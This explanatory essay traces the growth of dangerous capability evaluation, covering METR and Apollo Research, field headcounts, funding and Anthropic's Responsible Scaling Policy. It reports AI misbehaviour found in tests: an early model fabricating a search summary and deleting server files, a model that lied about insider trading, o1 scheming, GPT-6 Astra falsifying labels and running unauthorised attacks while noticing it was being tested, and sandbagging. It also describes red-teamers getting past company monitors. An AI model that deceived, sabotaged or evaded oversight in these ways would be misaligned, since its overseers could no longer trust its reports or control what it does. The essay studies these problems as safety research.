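# Why dangerous capability evaluation grew so fast: policy demand, researchers' beliefs and the case for the work

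## What dangerous capability evaluations are and how much of the field does them

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would make a catastrophe possible, regardless of whether it is inclined to do it. An evaluator might check whether a language model can talk a novice through growing a pathogen, break into a guarded computer network, or copy itself onto servers that its developer does not control. AI companies run these tests on their own models, often before release. Governments also run them, including Britain's through its AI Security Institute. So do third-party evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which are independent of the developer and test its models or review its safety claims.

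Dangerous capability evaluation was a very small field in the spring of 2023. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) set out much of its vocabulary, with co-authors from organisations including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. The paper dealt with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It reported that very few existing tests aimed at risks of that size and that outside auditors were scarce. By September 2025, three organisations that specialise in evaluations had about a hundred full-time staff between them, roughly a sixth of the technical AI safety workforce by one count. People may have moved into this work because governments, companies and funders wanted results, or because they had come to believe that AI would be hard to make safe in ways that testing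 could help with.

### From a threat to a threshold

Shevlane and colleagues name nine dangerous capabilities. Cyber-offence, persuasion, political strategy and weapons acquisition would mainly help a human who wants to do harm. Situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being trained, tested or used in the real world, would help a model evade its overseers. The other four are deception, long-horizon planning, AI development and self-proliferation, in which a model escapes its environment, earns money and buys computing power to run more AI systems.

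Nobody can measure "AI development" directly, so evaluators test models on specific tasks. In *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (July 2024), Barnes, who founded METR, described to the podcast host Daniel Filan how evaluators create these tasks. They start with a story of how something very bad could happen, work out which activities the model would have to carry out, and turn one of those activities into a task that a computer can run repeatedly.

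METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists automated AI research among the dangers for which companies set thresholds. In one threat scenario, a system does AI research so well that its successors arrive faster than people can check them. Part of an AI researcher's job is to make trained models run with less computation, so an evaluator can give the model under test a working AI system and ask it to get the same answers with less computation. The score is the size of the reduction. Barnes suggested setting the threshold at the reduction a top machine-learning engineer could achieve in a day.

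Barnes called tasks of this kind red or yellow lines, because a model that can do them needs serious precautions. A company that promises those precautions in advance has made an if-then commitment. Companies usually make these commitments in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that states which capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

Each step in turning a threat into a scored test loses some realism. An evaluator cannot let a model pay real criminals for servers, so the task must use a harmless substitute. The most faithful test might take several weeks and use thousands or tens of thousands of dollars of computing. Evaluators can run more tasks if each is shorter and cheaper, which reduces the effect of luck, but such tasks resemble the threat less closely. The human scores used for comparison are also noisy. Barnes recalled a research engineer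 from Anthropic who tried one of METR's tasks, spent the whole session on an ambitious idea that did not work, and scored nothing.

A benchmark is usually a set of questions with known answers. Barnes described an evaluation as a whole protocol, in which the evaluator first runs the model on practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to its ability, then runs the tasks that count. Evaluators take this care because models have an unusual mix of strengths and weaknesses. Medical and legal exams are a decent guide to how well a person will work as a doctor or lawyer, but a much worse guide to how well a model will.

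Success on a task is also better evidence of what a model can do than failure, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt, better tools or more training. In 2024 Barnes would not rule this out even for GPT-4, although outsiders had found fewer such improvements than METR had forecast. A model might also sandbag, which means performing below its real ability on a test.

Published results come in several forms, and the UK government's December 2025 *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* includes three. Models beat PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge. They helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work those people could not do before. The length of some cyber tasks that models could finish without human direction was doubling about every eight months.

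### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Alongside capability tests, Shevlane and colleagues called for alignment evaluations, which test for a propensity to do harm. A model may be able to write a computer worm but never do so unasked. Alignment evaluations check whether a model pursues long-term goals that nobody gave it, resists shutdown, seeks power, or colludes with other AI systems against people.

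Capability tests deliberately don't measure whether a model is inclined to cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. This rule doesn't require a theory of the model's motives, because a model that can't cause the harm won't, whatever its intentions. Once a model has those abilities, the case for its safety has to rest on evidence about what it will do, or on measures that would hold even if it tried to do harm. According to Barnes, the safety argument for the models of 2024 rested on capability results, but it might later have to rest on control or alignment evaluations.

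Evaluators have since moved some way towards testing models' propensities as well as their capabilities. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without authorisation, a finding about conduct as much as skill. In July, METR had outlined how independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after an incident. An organisation listed under "evaluations" in a headcount therefore does not spend all its time on dangerous capabilities. The category "capability evals" in Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) also includes tests for propensities.

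### Two explanations for the growth

How much good capability tests do depends partly on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to build advanced AI that reliably does what its developers intend. If alignment is easy, the tests matter mostly for misuse, because a well-behaved model can still help a terrorist. If the difficulty is somewhere in the middle, the tests could matter a great deal, because a timely warning gives developers the chance to slow down and fix the problem. If alignment is practically impossible, the tests can't lead to a fix and can only help persuade people to stop development.

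Nobody knows which of these worlds is real, so researchers work with credences, which are the probabilities they give to claims such as "alignment is very hard". To build a credence-weighted ranking of research areas, a person estimates how valuable each area would be at each level of difficulty, weights each estimate by how likely that level seems, and orders the areas by their averages. An area that is fairly useful in every world can then rank above one that is very useful in a single unlikely world. Two people who agree about what a test can do may still rank testing differently because one expects alignment to be easy and the other does not.

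Arb Research labels many research agendas with a "target case", a rough indication of how bad a scenario the work is meant for. General capability tests and autonomy tests get "average", weapons tests get "pessimistic", and self-replication tests get "worst-case". The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, so the labels are weak evidence, but they give some reason to doubt that evaluation work appeals only to people with one view of how hard alignment is.

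The belief explanation for the growth is that people joined the field because their own beliefs made testing a high priority. The demand explanation is that they were responding to policy demand, meaning requests, rules, promises or money from governments, AI companies and funders that create a use for evaluation results. We would expect the record to look different under each explanation.

| Evidence | If people followed policy demand | If people followed their beliefs about difficulty |
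|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Rules, promises and grants come first, and teams form or expand afterwards | Teams form while hardly anyone is asking for results |
| Reasons people gave | Laws, company policies, requests from officials, available jobs | How hard alignment is, and why testing helps at that difficulty |
| Who joined | People with widely scattered credences, many of them from government or security work | People with similar credences, unlike those of researchers in other areas |
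| When demand weakens | Hiring stalls and staff move to other areas | Staff stay and look for other support |

The order of events is the easiest of these to check and to misread. People can act on demand they expect, so an early founding date supports the belief explanation only if the founders weren't anticipating future laws. Evaluators also helped create the demand. METR helped prototype Responsible Scaling Policies, an early kind of frontier safety framework, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*. A founder who starts testing models because they think alignment is moderately hard, and then persuades companies to promise tests, is acting on belief, but the people who take the jobs those promises create may be responding to demand.

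Funders are hard to classify for a similar reason. Their grant money counts as policy demand, but they offer it because of what their own staff believe about the risks. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, told applicants in a call for proposals that ran into 2025 that capability evaluations were "not on track for the role they are expected to play".

Policy demand alone would have given companies enough reason to develop dangerous capability evaluations. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) argued that firms have reason to develop evaluations because governments increasingly require them, and that firms that do this work themselves can shape the tests to suit their own interests. Good results also help a firm's reputation. But Delaney and colleagues left the values of employees and managers out of their analysis because they could not tell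 how those values would affect research priorities. Their argument therefore makes the demand explanation plausible but does not test it against an explanation based on those values.

### Counting the evaluators

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) provides the most detailed headcount. It lists 70 technical AI safety organisations, and the 67 still active have 604 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. McAleese gives each organisation a single category. The three labelled "evals" together have 100 FTEs, about 17% of the active total.

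| Area | Active FTEs, 2025 | Share of 604 | Largest entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 122 | 20% | Anthropic 40, Goodfire 29 |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% | AI Security Institute 50, METR 31, Apollo Research 19 |
| AI control (getting safe work from a model nobody trusts) | 11 | 2% | Redwood Research 10 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed agents) | 8 | 1% | Dovetail Research 5 |

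Including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's ten listed FTEs would make agent foundations larger, but McAleese marks the institute's technical work as closed in 2024. The AI Security Institute, a government body, accounts for half of the evaluation FTEs. Without it, evaluations would make up 50 of 554 FTEs, about 9%.

All three evaluation groups in McAleese's list were founded in 2023, and they account for 100 of the 136 FTEs at the ten organisations founded that year. Of the 83 FTEs at organisations founded in 2024, 57 are in interpretability. This fits a little awkwardly with a simple version of the demand explanation, in which interest from governments and companies keeps leading people to found new evaluation groups, though existing groups may have met the demand by hiring.

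These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. Each organisation gets only one category, so the companies' own evaluation teams are counted in other rows. Arb Research lists several of these teams, including Preparedness at OpenAI, the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, and Frontier Safety Risk Assessment at Google DeepMind. McAleese puts all 15 of OpenAI's FTEs under "LLM safety", Google DeepMind's 30 under miscellaneous research, and Anthropic's 40 under interpretability. Without Anthropic, interpretability drops to 82, below evaluations, so the order of the table's two largest rows depends on how McAleese categorised one company.

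The 17% could be too high or too low. The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, while McAleese's estimate is 50. Using 100 would raise evaluations to about 23% of the field, but that is probably too high, because the institute also does research on alignment, control and safeguards. A reader of McAleese's post noticed that the estimates for past years keep going up, and suggested that the current total may be too low by 50 to 100%. If all the missing people work on something other than evaluations, the share falls to between 8 and 11%. The evidence supports only a rough range, from about a tenth to a quarter of the field.

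Arb Research's separate estimates roughly fit that picture. The review gives "100+" FTEs to capability evaluations, 10 to 50 each to autonomy tests and weapons tests, 30 to 60 to tests for scheming (when a model hides its aims from its overseers), and 5 to 50 to control. Adding these up would count some people twice, because METR staff appear under both capability and autonomy. Arb Research lists Redwood Research, the AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as all working on control, so control is bigger than McAleese's one-category count of 11 suggests. It still seems smaller than evaluation work.

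Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Nine of them, or 11%, were about safety evaluations, while 19 were about interpretability, 31 were about better methods of human feedback, and none were about control. The count probably understates the companies' evaluation work because it includes only papers, and companies report many test results in the long documents that accompany a new model. Arb Research says OpenAI's documents run to about 60 pages and contain much of the company's public safety work. The count also ends just as some areas were starting to grow quickly. By 2025, Arb Research could list 22 outputs on control, compared with 34 on capability evaluations.

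McAleese's count ends in September 2025, and METR has probably grown beyond 31 full-time equivalent staff since then. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months to expand its team and research, according to AI Engineer.

The data are weakest on timing, which matters most for deciding whether policy demand or researchers' beliefs drove the growth. McAleese assigns each organisation its 2025 size for every year since its founding. The resulting curve shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010 and the three evaluators with a combined 100 people at the start of 2023. McAleese's earlier count, from 2022, assumed instead that an organisation begins with one person and grows linearly. On that assumption, the three evaluators would have had 3 people in 2023, about 50 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. Neither curve comes from hiring records. The founding years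 are more reliable, but they can also mislead. For example, METR's work began in 2022 as ARC Evals, a project inside the Alignment Research Center.

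## METR and Apollo Research: evaluators founded before any law asked for them

In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small organisation where Paul Christiano worked on the theory of alignment, hired Beth Barnes, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, to try something more practical. Her project, ARC Evals, explored whether outsiders could test the most advanced AI models. In *ARC Evals is now METR* (2023), METR described this period as an incubation. METR still hosts the project's old home page, which lists Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as advisers. The team wrote there that it wasn't sure whether it would ever establish safety standards for AI companies.

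No law required companies to give such a team access, but the project tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, and also Anthropic's Claude. ARC published an update on both tests on 17 March 2023, according to METR's *Research* page.

The team wanted to know whether a model could survive on its own. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called this "autonomous replication and adaptation", meaning that a model could acquire resources, copy itself and cope with unfamiliar problems in the real world. A language model only produces text, so the team first wrote a small program that let it run code on a server, write out its reasoning, or hand part of a job to a fresh copy of itself. They then gave it tasks that could form part of an escape, such as writing a convincing scam message, or paying for a new server and starting a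 copy there.

Barnes described an early run with text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4. The model had to edit its own program to show how much more text it could take in. One copy sensibly asked a second copy to find where the code already dealt with this. The second copy searched, saved the results to a file and opened it, but the file was blank. It then reported that it had found matches and returned a made-up summary. The same model quite often deleted all the files on the server it was running on.

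These tests took a lot of human work. People had to make up the replies of a scam's supposed victim and, for some tasks, judge whether the model had succeeded. Testers also corrected a model's mistakes by hand to see whether it then finished the task or ran into more problems. This gave them a rough idea of how far the model was from succeeding alone.

The team thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get the versions of GPT-4 and Claude it tested close to autonomous replication without fine-tuning (further training). But better prompts and better supporting software made a large difference to the results, and the companies' own fine-tuning could raise a model's abilities even when it was unrelated to these tasks. The team left to future work any tests of agents fine-tuned to do well on them.

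ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a separate nonprofit called METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. An agency of the US Commerce Department had asked for public comments on AI accountability before the separation, but only after the project had tested two leading models. A June 2023 entry in METR's *Updates* records the team's answer.

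### Barnes's case for a trusted test

Barnes explained the project's purpose in early 2023, in a talk at an effective altruism conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. She thought it should be somebody's job to look at AI models and decide whether they were going to kill us, and her team was trying to take on that job.

Barnes imagines that a company has built an AI system that could wipe out humanity, then works backwards to ask why someone decided to build or release it. That person probably didn't intend a disaster. She sees two likely reasons for the decision, which could both apply. The people in charge may have wrongly believed the system was safe, or they may have known it was risky and gone ahead because they expected a competitor to do something dangerous anyway.

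A reliable test keeps a company from releasing a dangerous system in the belief that it is safe. Removing pressure from competitors is harder, and requires a test specific enough for companies to base if-then commitments on. A company that trusts its competitors to keep the same commitments has less reason to rush.

Barnes hoped this might delay dangerous systems by something like a year at a time when models were very capable, and that researchers could use the year to study those models and get their help with alignment research. Her case therefore depends, at least in part, on alignment being solvable with more time. She gave no estimate of how likely that was.

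Barnes thought any reasonable person would accept a rule that stopped them only from building something that would kill everyone. She saw poor measurements and distrust of auditors as the obstacles to getting AI companies to agree. She also thought conditional promises could get around disagreements about how hard alignment would be or how soon dangerous abilities would appear. A manager who doesn't expect a model to show a dangerous ability for many years gives up little by promising to act if one does. People with very different views on how hard alignment is can accept this argument, so it is hard to infer those views from their support for testing.

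Barnes wanted evaluators to write good standards before policymakers were much involved, persuade friendly companies to adopt them, and only then ask governments to make them mandatory. She thought people would be happy to use standards that someone else had worked out in detail. METR's early start is therefore mixed evidence on why the field grew. No law required the work, but Barnes expected governments to regulate AI and wanted evaluators to have tests ready when they did. She admitted that she wasn't sure exactly how the work would have an effect.

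She hardly mentioned alignment until near the end, when she took up common questions. She said alignment had nothing to do with why the models of early 2023 were safe. When her team tried to get text-davinci-003 to take over the world, the model didn't refuse, but it wasn't capable of doing it.

Barnes expected this to change as models improved. Evaluators would then have to ask whether a model would refuse in every situation, and whether it was only behaving well until it got a chance to do otherwise. She thought that for a while they could answer the easier question of whether the model was clever enough to plan that kind of deception. To catch a model that was sandbagging, testers could fine-tune it on the task. Barnes thought a model would need to be close to superintelligent to stop that training from working.

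She also discussed problems with her approach. The cost of the tests didn't worry her much, because a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can afford a few percent more to check it. She was more concerned that the tests relied on human judgement, since companies would object to rules that let an auditor favour one of them over another. The tests could also do harm. A startup might see a model run a scam in a test and build a product on the same ability, or developers might try to raise a score that was meant to measure danger, because "people are absurd danger monkeys". By default, her team did not publish its techniques, and it planned an oversight board of people who weren't strongly attached to the project.

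Barnes ended by asking people to apply for jobs at ARC Evals, which hadn't received many applications as of early 2023. Some people had told her they assumed it already had enough good candidates.

In 2026 Barnes described a less ambitious purpose for METR. She wanted it to keep working out how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are, so that a catastrophe wouldn't take the world by surprise. She wanted its staff to be "boring and neutral" and to explain rather than persuade. METR could help politicians respond sensibly if they become much more willing to act, and find problems that companies had missed in their own safety measures. It could also make it more likely that the public hears about serious incidents and that experts analyse them well.

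Barnes thought this view of METR's role had been fairly constant, but she didn't fully trust her memory and said she might once have emphasized conditional commitments more. She did emphasize them more in the 2023 talk, where they were her whole answer to the problem of competition between companies.

### Apollo Research and the deceptive model

Apollo Research launched in London on 29 May 2023 with a team of eight, led by Marius Hobbhahn. Its founders worried most about a model that hides its misalignment from the people overseeing it. In its founding announcement, Apollo Research called its approach "narrow and deep" and ARC Evals' approach broader and less deep. ARC Evals looked at many abilities, mainly by observing what models did. Apollo planned to focus on deception and to add interpretability research, because the founders expected that capable enough models would eventually fool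 any behavioural test.

The founders also planned to test for the components of deception separately, since this was safer than trying to produce full deception. A test might check whether a model has goals, can reason about how to achieve them, or understands its own situation. They compared this to finding out that someone has enough uranium for a bomb but can't build one.

In 2023, people worried about AI had to show that a model was dangerous. Apollo's founders hoped its demonstrations would shift the burden of proof to developers, as in medicine and aviation. They also promised that if their best tools weren't good enough, they would say so publicly and argue against building models that might be dangerous.

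Lee Sharkey, Hobbhahn and colleagues set out the reasoning in more detail that November, in Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). Without good tests, a company might discover that its AI system is misaligned only after releasing it and causing an accident, possibly a catastrophic one, so its first attempt at alignment would have to work. If evaluators can find the problem during training or before release, the developers can try again. Sharkey and colleagues called this turning alignment from a "single-shot" problem into a "many-shot" one. They also hoped that audits would slow risky projects, make companies more careful, and give politicians convincing evidence of danger.

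They wanted auditors to examine more than finished models. An auditor could object to the design of a training run before it started, check whether someone could steal the model, or review a company's plans for who would have access to it.

Sharkey and colleagues then listed what would have to be true for auditing to be worth the talent and time. They assumed that regulations would require external, independent audits. AI companies were friendly towards auditors in 2023, but the authors expected friction as models became more profitable and more dangerous. If companies could choose their own auditors, competition would push them towards cheaper and weaker audits, so the authors wanted regulators to choose instead. They also assumed that regulations would force companies to act on worrying results, because auditors in 2023 could only make recommendations and the authors saw little point in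 audits that didn't lead to action.

Another condition on the list is that researchers can solve alignment by finding and fixing faults in AI systems like the current ones. Auditing won't work if alignment is fundamentally impossible, or if a sudden jump in ability produces a system that can fool every audit at once. Apollo stated this condition more explicitly than Barnes did but, like her, didn't estimate how likely it was to hold. Some of the other conditions are practical: audits have to be affordable, the number of organisations able to build the most powerful systems has to be small, and developers must not train their models to pass the tests.

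Sharkey and colleagues thought audits could also backfire. A company might use a good result to reassure the public about a dangerous product, or to avoid legal responsibility after an accident. If developers keep only the models that pass every test, they may select the best deceivers. An auditor with only a few large customers has a reason to please them, a problem the authors compared to financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. They also pointed out that an organisation like theirs might lobby for more regulation rather than good regulation. They weren't very worried about this, because they thought AI had far too little regulation at the time.

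Apollo's founders started work before the rules existed, though they thought their plan needed those rules to succeed. They chose this kind of testing because they were concerned about deception, but they might not have set up an auditing organisation if they had expected governments to stay out of AI.

Apollo Research prepared a demonstration for Britain's AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023, in which a model traded on inside information in a simulation. It reported that the model "doubles down" when asked directly about the trade. Apollo also became a partner of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, and the UK AI Safety Institute later hired it to develop tests for deception. Apollo grew from 7 to 15 full-time equivalent staff in about eight months of its first year (Apollo Research, 2024). By then it had a government customer, so policy demand may explain some of that growth, even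 if it doesn't explain why Apollo was founded.

### Donors, contracts and investors

METR's first large-scale funding came in October 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of donors organised by the nonprofit TED. The donors gave about $38 million to Canary, a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND to develop and use tests for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million was for METR. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes plans to study how well AI systems can act on their own, and to help companies and governments run the tests. RAND's part was mainly about misuse.

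METR later raised much larger sums. In November 2025 it told donors that it could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026 for each of three areas: capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring (METR, 2025). By August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments, nearly five times the total for those areas. Donors may be spreading the money over several years, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. By then METR also planned to use the money for other work, including investigating AI incidents and tracking how much AI systems are speeding up their own development.

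METR doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations from employees of the leading ones. The companies do give it a significant amount of free access to their models, which it needs for its tests and also uses for other research and engineering. Some of its funding comes from governments that want to use the results. The AI Security Institute is among its donors, and a contract to assist the European AI Office provides a small part of its income.

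Apollo had a harder time raising money. It launched with some starter funding but was $1.4 million short for its first year. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 that June, and Open Philanthropy later added $2,178,700 for general support. By May 2024 Apollo had received donations from seven sources and had two commercial contracts, but its leaders were still spending much of their time on fundraising. Apollo lost some candidates to industry because it couldn't promise jobs quickly enough or match the salaries.

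In its *18-month update* (2024), Apollo reported income from donors and from commercial contracts with customers such as governments and AI companies. It had kept about nine months of funding in reserve on average, and was still looking for donors who would make recurring commitments of at least a million dollars. By then it had partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI institute, but evidently this demand for its work did not bring secure funding.

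Apollo's legal form has changed too. It began as a fiscally sponsored project of the nonprofit Rethink Priorities, and a separate Apollo foundation gained nonprofit status in the United States in late 2024. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. The founders had mentioned this possibility in 2023, but wrote that ideally donors or governments would pay for everything, because selling audits could create bad incentives. By 2026 they thought demand for Apollo's research and evaluations was growing too fast for a nonprofit to meet.

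Apollo raised money from investors led by the venture capital firm 50Y, mainly to develop products. Donors still fund part of its research and governance work. To protect its purpose, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who may put the mission ahead of other considerations, and it will add a second such seat if the board grows to six. Mission directors are supposed to be independent of the company and its funders. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, an official adviser to Apollo in 2024.

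### After models became capable enough

In December 2023 an evaluator could still argue that a model was safe because it wasn't capable of much harm. Within a year, Apollo had to give up one version of that argument. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports test results starting in August 2024, when GPT-4o reasoned poorly about itself and others while acting as an agent. Apollo judged it unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. Four months later, Apollo found that OpenAI's o1 was capable of simple scheming when its instructions gave it a goal and it then learned that the goal conflicted with what its developers wanted.

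After the o1 result, Apollo stopped relying on the general argument that models can't scheme and recommended that developers monitor the written reasoning of their most capable models. It planned to test next whether a scheming model could do serious damage, for example by planting a hidden flaw in another AI system. The argument that a scheming model couldn't do such damage has weakened as well. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex got nearly perfect scores on Apollo's tests of whether a model could sabotage AI research, and did better than the humans who had tried them.

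Evaluators still needed evidence about what models are inclined to do, which is hard to get when a model can recognise a test. In September 2025, OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* presented joint work with Apollo on a training method that significantly reduced scheming but didn't eliminate it. The models were also getting better at recognising the tests, so some of the improvement may not have been real.

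The problem was worse a year later. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but 41 to 51% of Astra's samples included a statement that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo had three days to test a nearly finished version, and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence about its alignment either way. That month, Hobbhahn told the US Senate that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse, which is close to the public warning that Apollo's founders had promised in 2023.

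Apollo had changed its priorities by then. In its *Apollo Update May 2026*, it ranked evaluations second, behind research into how and why scheming arises, because tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do. Its researchers study whether training models on longer tasks makes them more deceptive or more inclined to seek resources. They expect future models to be much harder to align than current ones. Apollo also has a team that develops monitoring software and sells Watcher, which can block or record what AI coding agents do.

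METR has broadened its work for a different reason. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Barnes argued that companies and evaluators were focusing too much on tests shortly before a model's public release. By then the company has spent a huge amount of money on the model and will find it hard not to use it. Staff may already be using it, and someone could steal it. A company can usually withdraw a model after releasing it, unless it has published the model for anyone to download. Barnes even thought that delaying a release could do harm, because outsiders would have less chance to discover that the model was dangerous before the company built a stronger one. She wanted companies to assess the risks before and during large training runs.

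METR has recently looked more at what happens inside companies. It reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and in October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk from misalignment. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new weaknesses.

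For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that AI agents inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without any human knowing. Barnes had set motives aside in 2023, but evaluators could no longer do so. METR still tests capabilities, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 before their release in 2026.

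### Access on the companies' terms

Evaluators can do very little of this work unless a company cooperates. In her 2023 talk, Barnes said her team couldn't share much of its work publicly. METR has since gained much more access, but it still can't publish everything it sees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could freely share its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

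METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended on the removed material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they still can't check METR's reasoning. That matters a lot here because METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. METR's refusal to take money from AI companies protects it from financial pressure from them, but it doesn't let readers see the evidence.

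Apollo depends on companies for both access and income. Of the 18 model assessments on its list from August 2024 to October 2026, 13 were for OpenAI. Its founders warned of a similar situation in 2023, when they wrote that auditors with a few major customers would have a reason to please them. The list gives some evidence that Apollo hasn't simply told companies what they want to hear. Apollo reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any leading model it had studied before, and it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

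Apollo Research now wants evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. It argues that outsiders need deeper access because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well during it and differently afterwards. In a September 2026 blog post, it also argued that tests of finished models could not have caught problems such as that year's incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem had arisen much earlier in development.

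In November 2026 Apollo Research announced a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators would spend four months examining training, evaluations and the company's internal use of its models. The evaluators plan to publish reports, including on the limits of what they could do. Four months is much better than the three days Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI agreed to the pilot voluntarily, whereas Apollo's founders had argued in 2023 that regulators should choose the auditors.

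## Company safety frameworks and the laws built on them

METR and Apollo can test a model only if its developer lets them. In 2023 the leading AI companies began to adopt policies that set out when they would test their models and what they would do if the results were bad. These policies gave evaluators regular work, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States later turned parts of the policies into legal duties.

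The earliest promises committed companies to look for dangers, but not to do anything in particular if they found one. In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments by several AI companies. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists a commitment to internal and external red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave or do harm, in areas including biology and cybersecurity. The companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered much the same issues.

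Two months later Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR had helped design. It was the first frontier safety framework, and it tied test results to precautions.

### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic starts by naming a dangerous ability and deciding how much of it would be too much. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the rare experts, perhaps a few hundred people in the world, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new kind of weapon.

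Evaluators then look for evidence that is safe to collect. They can ask a model difficult questions about biology, or run a trial in which people with and without its help attempt harmless laboratory work. Then someone has to judge whether the results put the model above the threshold.

If they do, or if the company can't rule it out, the company must have certain safeguards. Anthropic calls the safeguards for the lower threshold ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. They include classifiers, AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. They also include stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that the biological risk was low.

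Safeguards need testing too. Anthropic uses its own red-teamers and pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give answers it should refuse. When the company trains a better model, evaluators have to test for dangerous abilities again.

Anthropic's original policy required it to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in how efficiently developers use it. Anthropic also had to test every three months, because developers can improve a model after its main training. The tests had to give a warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute below the real threshold. Because this buffer was larger than the fourfold gap between tests, a model shouldn't have been able to cross the threshold unnoticed.

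Anthropic loosened these rules in October 2024. It had found that testing every three months left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods, so it extended the interval to six months. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because it didn't think the science of evaluation was mature enough to support such an exact figure. Evaluators now had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than run a list of tests chosen in advance. Making that case takes more judgement and writing.

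A test can also stop being useful before anyone rewrites the policy. An easy biology test can reassure people while models fail it, but once models pass, evaluators need a harder one to find out how dangerous the models are. Sometimes a company changes its mind about how dangerous a capability is. Anthropic's first policy treated autonomous replication, the ability that METR's founders had tested in GPT-4 and Claude, as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify those safeguards, and made reaching that level a reason for further testing instead.

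The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to settle. Anthropic added it in October 2024, split it into two levels in March 2025, replaced them with a single level in February 2026, and revised that level in April and July. Under the July wording, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. A model also crosses it if AI progress doubles in speed, automated research plausibly explains a substantial part of the increase, and the trend looks likely to speed up further.

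Doubling the pace of progress more than doubles a year's gain. If developers normally use three times as much computation each year and become three times as efficient with it, the yearly gain is ninefold. Two such years of progress in one would make it 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

Giving a model a set of tasks and scoring the results cannot show whether that has happened. Someone has to compare AI progress with its fastest earlier pace over at least three generations of models, and work out how much of any acceleration came from AI and how much from extra staff or computing power. METR did this kind of work in its October 2026 assessment of research at Anthropic, and Anthropic may have to repeat it for as long as it keeps building better models.

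### The idea spreads to other companies

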